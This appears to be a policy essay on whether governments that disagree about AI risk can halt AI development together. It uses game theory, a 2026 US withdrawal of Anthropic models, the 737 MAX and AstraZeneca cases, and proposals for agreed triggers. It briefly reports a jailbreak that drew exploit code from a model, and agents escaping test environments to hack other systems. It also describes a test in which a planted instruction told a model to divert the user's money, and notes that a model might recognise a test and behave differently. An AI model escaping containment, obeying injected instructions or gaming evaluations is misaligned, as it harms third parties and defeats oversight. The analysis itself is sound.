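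A formula in a 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, can show the effect of a difference in beliefs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and builds only if it expects the other to build. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma.

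According to the post, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes a certain threshold. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Suppose doom is 49 times as bad, which makes the threshold 2%. Norland, which puts the chance of doom at 5%, is in a stag hunt, while Sudland, which puts it at 1%, is in a prisoner's dilemma. Sudland will build whether or not Norland does. Norland would hold back if Sudland did, but it can see that Sudland will build, so it builds too.

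*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When AI development gets ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of disaster. If the risk is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. If it is high, only restraint is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The two firms face the same risk, but two governments could disagree about which range it falls in. One might think that only restraint makes sense while the other thinks that only racing does.

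#### When fear of catastrophe speeds up the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares going first with going second in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, and lets the two sides disagree about whose AI would be safer. If both sides' AI is equally safe, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, because a country suffers the same disaster whether it or its rival causes it.

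If a country believes its own AI would be safer than a rival's, fear of a catastrophe gives it an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. Suppose Norland thinks its own AI has a 95% chance of being safe and Sudland's has a 90% chance. With a loss of 1,000, the premium is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. If Norland came to think a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the premium would rise to 100, and Norland would race harder.

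This belief is easy to hold when a rival is sceptical. A government that sees little danger has little reason to take precautions, so Norland could sincerely conclude that it must build advanced AI before Sudland does. Sudland might think the same about Norland, perhaps because it considers Norland's engineers careless.

Tan's result depends on the race having already begun, with no option for both sides to stop. It better explains what a worried government might do after a joint halt has failed than why the halt failed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that a government can influence what its rival does.

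### Why rivals discount each other's warnings

Norland could warn Sudland about the risks of AI. But Norland would gain from a halt in Sudland even if AI were safe, because Norland's companies would face less competition. Sudland knows this, so it has reason to discount the warning, even if the officials who give it are sincere.

Suppose Sudland thinks there is a 30% chance that Norland has alarming evidence. If Norland would give a warning with or without such evidence, hearing it should leave Sudland's estimate at 30%. If Norland would always warn when it had the evidence but only one time in ten when it didn't, the warning should raise Sudland's estimate to 81%.

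The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's games behaved similarly. They mostly used their pledges to show what they intended to give when the range was narrow, but when it was wide they used them mainly to get others to give more, and many then gave less than they had promised. A government that hears a rival's alarm about AI has to consider whether the rival is raising it mainly to get others to hold back, and might not hold back itself.

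Unsupported claims can also backfire. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up the race and accept Soviet demands, but it built missiles faster instead. By 1961 the Americans had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

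A warning is more believable when a bluffer would lose more than it gained by giving it. Suppose Norland would gain 8 from reduced competition if Sudland halted. Norland would then accept a loss of up to 8 to bring about the halt, even if it were not worried about AI. A three-month pause that lost Norland 1 would therefore be little evidence that it was afraid, but a pause that lost it 15 would be hard to explain unless it was.

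Evidence that Sudland can check would be cheaper and probably more convincing. Norland could let Sudland's testers repeat the experiment that alarmed it, or show them the records of an accident that embarrassed one of its companies. It could also invite inspectors into its data centres to show that it would accept the limits it wants for others. Even then, the two sides may interpret the evidence differently. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, and that diplomacy cannot entirely resolve this.

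The most convincing evidence may also be the most dangerous to share. If Norland showed that its model could do most AI research unaided, it would also reveal to Sudland that such a model was possible and that Norland had one. Sudland might respond by speeding up its own work, as the United States did after the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, when Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. Norland could reduce this risk by demonstrating the danger on an older model, or through testers whom both sides trust, though an older model might not be frightening enough.

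### Would a halt succeed if everyone agreed on the risk?

Some people would say that this focus on beliefs is misplaced, because competing interests and weak verification would make a halt fail whatever governments thought about the danger. On this view, even if every government put the risk at 5%, each would still want to win the AI race, and none could be sure that the others had stopped.

Verification is weak. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Proving that those chips were not training a large model would be harder. Inspectors might have to re-run some of the work in a facility that both sides trusted, or limit the flow of data between groups of chips so that the groups could run models for users but not train one together. A cheat could spread the training over many smaller sites.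 Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed needed years of development. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 more than 1,300 computer scientists were still urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

Secrecy makes restraint less stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model too. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempted it is to cheat.

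Suppose, in the example, that both governments put the risk at 5%, but each sees a 60% chance that the other will secretly carry on. Cheating would lower r to 0.1 and add 10 to the honest side's cost of halting. On average, r is then 0.26 and the cost of halting is 16, so the threshold is about 6.2% and neither halts. If inspections cut the chance of cheating to 20%, the threshold falls to about 2.9% and both halt.

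| Norland's estimate | Sudland's estimate | Other conditions | Result | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Each trusts the other to stop | Both halt | None |
| 5% | 5% | Each sees a 60% chance of cheating | Neither halts | Weak verification |
| 5% | 5% | Halting would cost Sudland 30 | Sudland refuses, then Norland gives up | Sudland's interests |
| 5% | 1% | Each trusts the other to stop | Sudland refuses, then Norland gives up | Differing assessments |
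| 1% | 1% | Each trusts the other to stop | Neither halts | Shared doubt |

The objection therefore explains the second and third rows, where the governments agree and a halt still fails, but not the fourth. Perfect inspections would show Sudland that Norland had stopped, but would give Sudland no reason to think stopping was worthwhile.

Interests also depend partly on beliefs. If Sudland cheated, it would avoid the loss of 10 from halting and might gain another 10 from its lead. But it would also bring back some of the danger, by its own estimate. If it put the risk at 10%, cheating would mean an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40, twice what it stood to gain. If it put the risk at 1%, the expected loss would be only 4. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable once countries think the harm from a rushed AI would outweigh the advantage of being first.

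Scepticism also makes verification harder to build. Scher and Thiergart think physical access could often make up for missing technology, but they assume governments are strongly committed to reducing the risk. A government that puts the risk at 1% has little reason to let a rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

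## What has happened when one government stopped a technology and others judged the risk differently?

Real governments have had disagreements like the one between the imaginary Norland and Sudland. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models that US allies wanted to keep using. Governments also disagreed about whether to ground an airliner in March 2019 and whether to suspend a vaccine in March 2021, although they had much of the same evidence.

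### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations defending their software against hackers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

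Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to the company cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military uses he had in mind. The danger he cited was misuse, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that officials feared losing control of the models.

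The evidence came from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, meaning a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested produced the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models could check it. If it is right, foreign spies could still get everything this jailbreak offered from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Officials may have worried more about a broader jailbreak in the future, which could have given the public Mythos 5's hacking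 abilities.

The administration also justified the order partly by the company's conduct. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with the company had failed, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint. The two sides had been feuding for months over military uses of Anthropic's models, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. An ally could reasonably wonder whether the order reflected a national assessment of the risk or a quarrel with the company.

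### Did the allies share the American assessment?

There is no public evidence that Washington consulted its allies before the order, though it may have done so privately. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that such letters do not need the State Department's formal approval. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Some members of Congress had not seen that evaluation, since Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent six days after the order, asks for its factual basis.

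European users got no warning either. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among those cut off. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation.

Britain offers the best evidence of how an ally assessed the danger, because its AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 16 June in which one peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances. The minister did not dispute this, and said the government had responded by advising companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

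So British officials apparently knew of weaknesses at least as worrying as the one Amazon found, and still thought advice was enough. The minister would not comment on the American decision, but Downing Street was lobbying for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who gave the request "zero chance". The British government wanted the models back, so it presumably did not think them too dangerous for its own citizens, although it could still have agreed that Chinese intelligence officers should not have them.

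Other governments were more willing to talk about the order than about the danger:

| Government | On the danger | On the order |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | New models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns" | Such measures should not discriminate against partners |
| France | President Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials see the danger | "Strictly nationalist" |
| Britain | The institute had tested the models for risks | The AI minister objected to "a decision taken in another country" |
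| Canada | No view reported | "Nobody's done anything wrong", but countries rely too heavily on a few models |

Bertuzzi (2026) reports the Commission's remarks in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, and Newsday (2026) reports Macron's. Ingham (2026) quotes the British minister in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, and Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes the Canadian prime minister. The four speakers did not call the danger imaginary, but they also did not say it justified withdrawing the models.

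It is unclear how much the leaders discussed the order at the G7 summit that week. Macron said he had pleaded forcefully for access, and Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports talks with Lutnick on the sidelines. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the leaders did not discuss the order with the American side. Both accounts could be true if the leaders talked about future access and avoided the reasons for the order.

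The allies mostly concluded that they needed their own AI. On 16 June, the French prime minister announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral, because it could not rely solely on "the goodwill of certain partners" (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. These projects may achieve little, but any that succeed will add to the number of developers that a coordinated halt has to stop.

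#### The return

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 waited longer.

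Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. The company promised the US government fuller early access to its most advanced models. No ally appears to have had a say in whether the danger existed or whether it was over.

### Why a withdrawal is not a halt

The order, a single letter, made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide within about a day, and no other government had to issue a similar one. This worked because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The US government could not do the same to an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

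But the order only restricted who could use two named models. It did not require Anthropic to stop training anything, and the company's American staff could lawfully keep working with both models. Losing its foreign staff's help for two weeks may have slowed research a little. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that restricting models just before release does not slow development at the frontier. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, at the start of September (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Withdrawing a model also would not stop it from escaping from inside the company.

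Export controls would also be a poor model for other governments to copy. They restrict what leaves the country that has a technology, and Britain had no copy of Fable 5 whose export it could restrict. Their legal basis is doubtful even in the United States. Mayer Brown notes that three official opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 did not treat using software remotely as an export. One of Anthropic's customers also sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

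Allies could also learn little from the order about the American threshold for a halt. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. Someone who favours a halt could accept this reasoning and welcome the result, but the government did not apply the standard to everyone, so allies could not tell what would trigger the next order.

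### Europe investigates American companies

In the autumn of 2026 the European Commission acted on a risk that had arisen in American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission asked the two companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

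This is far slower than the June withdrawal. The best-known break-in was in July, about five months before the reported plan for formal investigations, and neither company has had to stop anything. The slower process could still be more useful to other governments. A formal investigation has to establish what happened and which rule the company broke. Another regulator could compare those findings with its own evidence, whereas Lutnick's letter gave allies no such findings.

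The Commission is also in a weaker position than the US government, which can cut off Europeans' access to an American model. Even if the AI Act turns out to cover tests inside a company, the Commission can restrict a model only in Europe. It could not stop an American company such as OpenAI from building the model, running the same tests in California, or selling it everywhere else.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019

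On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. On 11 March China's aviation regulator ordered the country's airlines to ground the model. It pointed out that both planes were newly delivered and had crashed soon after take-off, and said it had zero tolerance for safety hazards.

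The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX in the United States, reached a different conclusion from the same two crashes. It said on 11 March that it had no data from which to draw conclusions, and on 12 March that it had found "no systemic performance issues". Britain and then the European Union's regulator grounded the MAX that day. The British regulator acted because it did not have enough information from the flight recorders, whereas the FAA had treated a lack of data as a reason not to act.

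The regulators therefore disagreed largely about the burden of proof. The FAA wanted evidence linking the crashes before it grounded the aircraft, while China and the Europeans wanted evidence that the crashes were unrelated before they let it fly.

Two pieces of evidence ended the disagreement on 13 March. Satellite tracking showed that the Ethiopian plane had climbed and dived in a pattern similar to that of the Indonesian plane, and Canada grounded the MAX that morning after its experts studied the track. Investigators at the crash site had also found a jackscrew, part of the tail mechanism, in a position that would have pushed the nose down. Hours after Canada acted, the FAA grounded the aircraft, citing the wreckage and the refined satellite data.

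The FAA may also have been responding to its isolation. By the previous evening, airlines had stopped flying about two-thirds of the world's MAX 8s, and President Trump himself announced the American decision. But the FAA did have new physical evidence that answered the question it had been asking. The flight recorders were not yet available. Ethiopia had chosen to send them to France rather than the United States, and they arrived the day after the American grounding.

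Some people suspected China of using the crash against an American company during a trade war. This is possible, but Chinese airlines had 96 of the roughly 387 aircraft in service, so the grounding hurt them too. China's judgement was also easy to test, because the flight recorders would soon show whether the crashes had a common cause. They showed that in both crashes, faulty readings from a sensor had led flight-control software to force the nose down repeatedly.

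In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the public learned of the estimate only at a congressional hearing a year later. Boeing had also misled the FAA about the software. Foreign regulators that deferred to the FAA were therefore relying on an agency that had not shared its own figures and did not have all of Boeing's.

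Governments that had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX did not agree on when to let it fly again. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, and the EU followed in January 2021 after its own review. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA's clearance.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine, March 2021

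Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine on 11 March 2021, after reports of blood clots in people who had received it. Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. Britain, where Oxford University had developed the vaccine and AstraZeneca has its headquarters, kept using it. The British regulator said the reported clots were no more common than expected without vaccination.

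Italy in effect followed its neighbours in suspending the vaccine, without sharing their view of the danger. The head of its medicines agency called the suspension a political choice, made because Germany, France and others had stopped.

Germany and Britain also had different data, and each government read its own figures correctly. Germany had found seven cases of a rare clot in the brain among 1.6 million people who had received the vaccine, while Britain had reported five among 11 million. The German rate was almost ten times as high, partly because the clots turned out to be more common in younger people. Germany had at first limited the vaccine to people under 65, while Britain had started with the elderly.

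The European Medicines Agency (EMA) pooled the data and on 18 March reported 25 cases of unusual clotting among about 20 million vaccinated people in Britain and the European Economic Area. It concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccination the next day. On 7 April, after studying 86 cases, the agency said that the clots should count as a very rare side effect. It again found that the benefits outweighed the risks and did not recommend an age limit.

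Even so, governments adopted different rules:

| Country | March 2021 | By mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Continued | Under-40s should preferably have another vaccine |
| Germany | Suspended for four days | Mainly for people aged 60 and over |
| France | Suspended for four days | For people aged 55 and over |
| Sweden | Suspended | For people aged 65 and over |
| Denmark | Suspended | Dropped it |
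| Norway | Suspended | Dropped it |

The EMA's review could not restore uniform rules because the agency decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough for sale in the EU, while each government decides whom to vaccinate and with which vaccine. The right choice for each government depended on how many people were catching the virus and which other vaccines were available.

Researchers at Cambridge University's Winton Centre estimated that AstraZeneca's vaccine would cause about 1.1 serious clots for every 100,000 people in their twenties. Over 16 weeks it would keep 0.8 of those 100,000 people out of intensive care if infections were low, but 6.9 if infections were as common as at Britain's winter peak. Two governments that accepted these figures could therefore make opposite decisions about the same age group. Denmark had few infections and enough of the other vaccines, and the head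 of its health authority said he would have used AstraZeneca's in a worse epidemic.

The governments came to agree fairly closely on the vaccine's danger but not on C, the cost of stopping in the rule for halting. That cost may also have included a loss of public trust. In a YouGov poll from 12 to 18 March, a period covering most of the German suspension, 55% of Germans called the vaccine unsafe.

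### How the cases compare

| Case | Speed | Shared data | Cost of stopping | Government hosting the producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Offline worldwide within about a day | Almost none | Fairly low, since older models stayed available | Acted first |
| Commission inquiries | About five months before formal investigations were due | Mostly the companies' own answers | None so far | No halt order |
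| 737 MAX | The US followed China in under three days | Poor at first, then decisive | About $20 billion for Boeing | Among the last |
| AstraZeneca | Large EU states followed Denmark in four days | Good once pooled | High where infections were rising | Continued |

With the 737 MAX and the vaccine, the government hosting the producer was slower to act than many others. It had the most to lose, and the US government also had to defend its own approval of the aircraft. The June withdrawal is only an apparent exception, because the US government aimed that order at foreigners. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else. A halt to training would mainly affect American companies, so the 737 MAX is probably a better guide to how the US government would respond to one.

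In both of the older cases, good shared data helped only where the governments disagreed about a fact. Evidence from the jackscrew and the satellite track settled whether the two crashes looked alike. The EMA's figures could not settle how much risk Denmark should accept when it had other vaccines to use. Better tests of AI models also would not settle how much risk a government should accept.

The comparison is weakest on evidence of harm. In March 2019 regulators had two crashes that had killed 346 people, and in March 2021 they had patients with an unusual combination of symptoms. They also knew roughly how often airliners crash and how often people get clots, so they could tell when something was abnormal. Nobody has such a baseline for loss of control of AI. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests and escapes such as the one in July, and governments disagree about what it means.

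Aviation and medicine also had established regulators. Countries have recognised each other's aircraft certificates under a treaty since the 1940s, and Britain belonged to the EMA's system until shortly before the dispute over the vaccine. Officials who disagreed about the decision still agreed on how to investigate a crash or classify a clot. AI has no comparable institution. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a transatlantic forum because governments had nowhere to resolve the dispute over Fable 5.

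A government could also protect its own people from the MAX or the vaccine without anyone else's agreement. Once China had grounded its MAX fleet, passengers on Chinese airlines were safe from the fault even while American airlines kept flying the plane. Regulators in 2019 could therefore act separately and wait for the others to accept the evidence, since each day's delay mainly endangered passengers on the airlines still flying the MAX. If an American company lost control of a dangerous AI model, a Chinese halt order would do little to protect people in China, so governments that had already stopped would share the risk of the others' delay.

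## Can governments that disagree about the risk still halt together?

Governments that disagree about AI risk could try to bring their assessments closer together. Most of their joint work so far has this aim, and it has produced a United Nations panel and a network of testing institutes. They could also agree on a measure without resolving their disagreement about the risk, as governments did in 1987 to protect the ozone layer.

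### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The Secretary-General picked them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel writes an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, along with shorter briefs. Its mandate excludes military AI and policy recommendations, so it could warn that a type of model was becoming uncontrollable but could not recommend that governments stop training it.

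The United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". This objection is to the UN's authority, so better science from the panel would not answer it.

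The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. It found that three things had come together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but worried and sceptical governments could both quote it in support of their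 views.

The brief came out about two months after the break-in, which is fast for a UN body. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. But the AI panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and two months would still be too long if a model were escaping.

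A government that wants to dismiss the panel can easily find a reason. Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and Ukraine objected to a Russian member who, it said, helped run a state-owned bank. In November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft that dealt partly with support for the panel, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. Canada called its own objections mainly procedural, so the vote is little evidence about the panel's science, but it shows how quickly a text about the panel can divide the UN into blocs.

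### Testing models together

The testing network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have published three joint tests. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the latest, from July 2025, in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led tests of hacking. In Singapore's part, two models carried out tasks in nine languages using simulated tools. Some of the tasks were harmless in themselves, but a file the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. Two other models judged whether the first two had behaved safely, and people then checked the judgements.

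Seah and colleagues say the members were still learning how to test AI agents, so the results were not the main point. Only the hacking tests deal with anything close to the dangers that might justify a halt. The network's first guidance, published in July 2026, covers automated tests of language models. The members have yet to settle how to test the larger systems built around those models.

A government can also join a test without being able to run one, in which case it still has to take the result on trust. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the last exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them.

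Andy Burnham's offer to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute could help change this, especially in countries outside the network, such as China and India.

None of the main sources of shared evidence has the full support of both leading AI powers:

| Source of evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Voted against it | Voted for it |
| Network of AI institutes | Member, but missed the third joint test | Not a member |
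| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Nominated nobody to its advisory panel | Nominated an adviser |

NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says its testing centre will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. The dialogue between the United States and China could fill the gap, but neither government has announced any joint test.

### Does shared science move governments?

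The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has been trying to get governments to act on climate change since 1988. The Council on Foreign Relations cites climate change as proof that a panel with scientific credibility and political backing can spur collective action. The timing gives this claim some support. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later. In 2018 it reported on what limiting warming to 1.5°C would require, and Britain's official climate advisers drew on that report when they recommended the net-zero target that became law in 2019.

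But annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but we can't know. Some governments also remained unpersuaded. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a UN text that would have "welcomed" the 1.5°C report.

George W. Bush's decision in 2001 is the most instructive for AI. He acknowledged that human activity had largely caused the rise in greenhouse gases, but rejected the Kyoto Protocol because it would hurt the American economy and placed no limits on China or India. Shared science had brought his assessment closer to Europe's, but he still would not accept the same measure. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

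Shared science seems to help most when a government is already willing to act and needs to know how far to go. Relying on it to persuade a government with strong reasons to continue would be unwise, and there is much less time for slow persuasion on AI than on climate change.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments can avoid arguing about probability in a crisis by deciding beforehand what would make them stop. American stock exchanges, for example, normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. They did this four times in March 2020 without anyone first having to agree on how likely a crash was.

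For AI, governments could each promise to halt the training of more capable models for three months if agreed testers confirm that a model has copied itself to an outside server unprompted. Suppose each country would lose 1 from such a halt, as in the earlier example. Norland sees a 40% chance that the event will happen in the next two years, so it expects to lose 0.4 by making the promise. Sudland, which doubts the danger, sees a 2% chance, so it can sign while expecting to lose only 0.02.

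This works only if Sudland doubts that the event will happen. If it expects models to copy themselves but doesn't think that matters much, it would see signing as a large sacrifice. Negotiators would need an event that sceptics consider both unlikely and alarming.

A government may also dispute whether the trigger's conditions have been met. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed any participant to report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. The old sanctions would then return within 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and Western members could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China had agreed to the procedure, but they called its use invalid and refused to recognise the result.

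Lawyers would have even more room to dispute an AI trigger. The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. If a treaty had used that wording in July 2026, the US government could have argued that people did stop OpenAI's agents, while another government could have pointed out that the agents had broken into another company before they were stopped.

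Developers could game a trigger too, by giving testers a weaker version of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of the chip that can confirm which model is inside, but they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Even if the developer doesn't cheat, a model that recognised the test could produce misleading results.

A trigger for a coordinated halt therefore needs an event that outsiders can observe, testers named in advance, and a halt short enough that a government would rather comply than dispute it. Such a trigger would be more useful for starting a halt than for sustaining one.

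### Agreement for different reasons

Governments can support the same measure for different reasons. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they fear that AI will escape human control, but they note that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so people who do not share their main fear might still support it.

| Reason for supporting a halt | What the government would most want to stop | When it might withdraw support |
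|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing control | Training of more capable models | When researchers can show that such models are safe |
| Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Release of models with those abilities | When safeguards or defences improve |
| Loss of jobs | Use of AI to replace workers | When workers have other support |
| Restraining a rival | The rival's training | When it expects to win the race |

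A ban on training larger models would give each of these governments some of what it wants. But a government worried about jobs might find the ban too narrow, because companies could still replace workers with existing models. A government worried about cyberattacks might want to exempt developers with good security, but that exemption would not reassure a government that feared the model itself.

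The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how differing aims can limit an agreement. Some supporters wanted to end radioactive fallout, while others hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons or the arms race. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, under water and in space. The ban dealt with most of the fallout, but the three countries continued testing underground for decades. An AI agreement could similarly end public releases of dangerous models while companies kept training them in private. That would be a poor result for anyone whose main fear was recursive self-improvement.

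### Paying and pressing the doubters

Disagreement can even make a deal possible. In the example of the failed joint halt, Norland puts the risk at 5% and expects a joint halt to prevent a loss of 25 at a cost of 10, a net gain of 15. Sudland puts the risk at 1% and expects to prevent a loss of 5 at the same cost, so it expects to lose 5 overall. If Norland paid Sudland 8, both would expect to gain without either changing its estimate of the risk.

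Once Sudland knows that Norland pays doubters, it has a reason to sound more doubtful than it is. It is also hard to imagine what anyone could offer the United States, whose president sees the lead in AI as the prize. Compensation seems more useful for countries that want data centres or access to AI, and Scher and colleagues propose offering them AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

A government could pressure others to halt instead of paying them, but governments under pressure look for ways around it. American export controls on chips led to large-scale smuggling and encouraged China to make its own. After the order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, France adopted a French alternative. Both countries had learned that depending on the United States was risky, and neither had become less worried about AI as a result.

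### What worked for the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The science remained highly uncertain over the next decade. The US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it.

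Governments disagreed about what to do about CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and opened the negotiations by seeking cuts of up to 95%. The European Community, whose companies made over 40% of the world's CFCs, preferred to cap production. Reagan's officials were divided, and his interior secretary reportedly preferred having people wear hats and sunglasses for protection to agreeing to a treaty.

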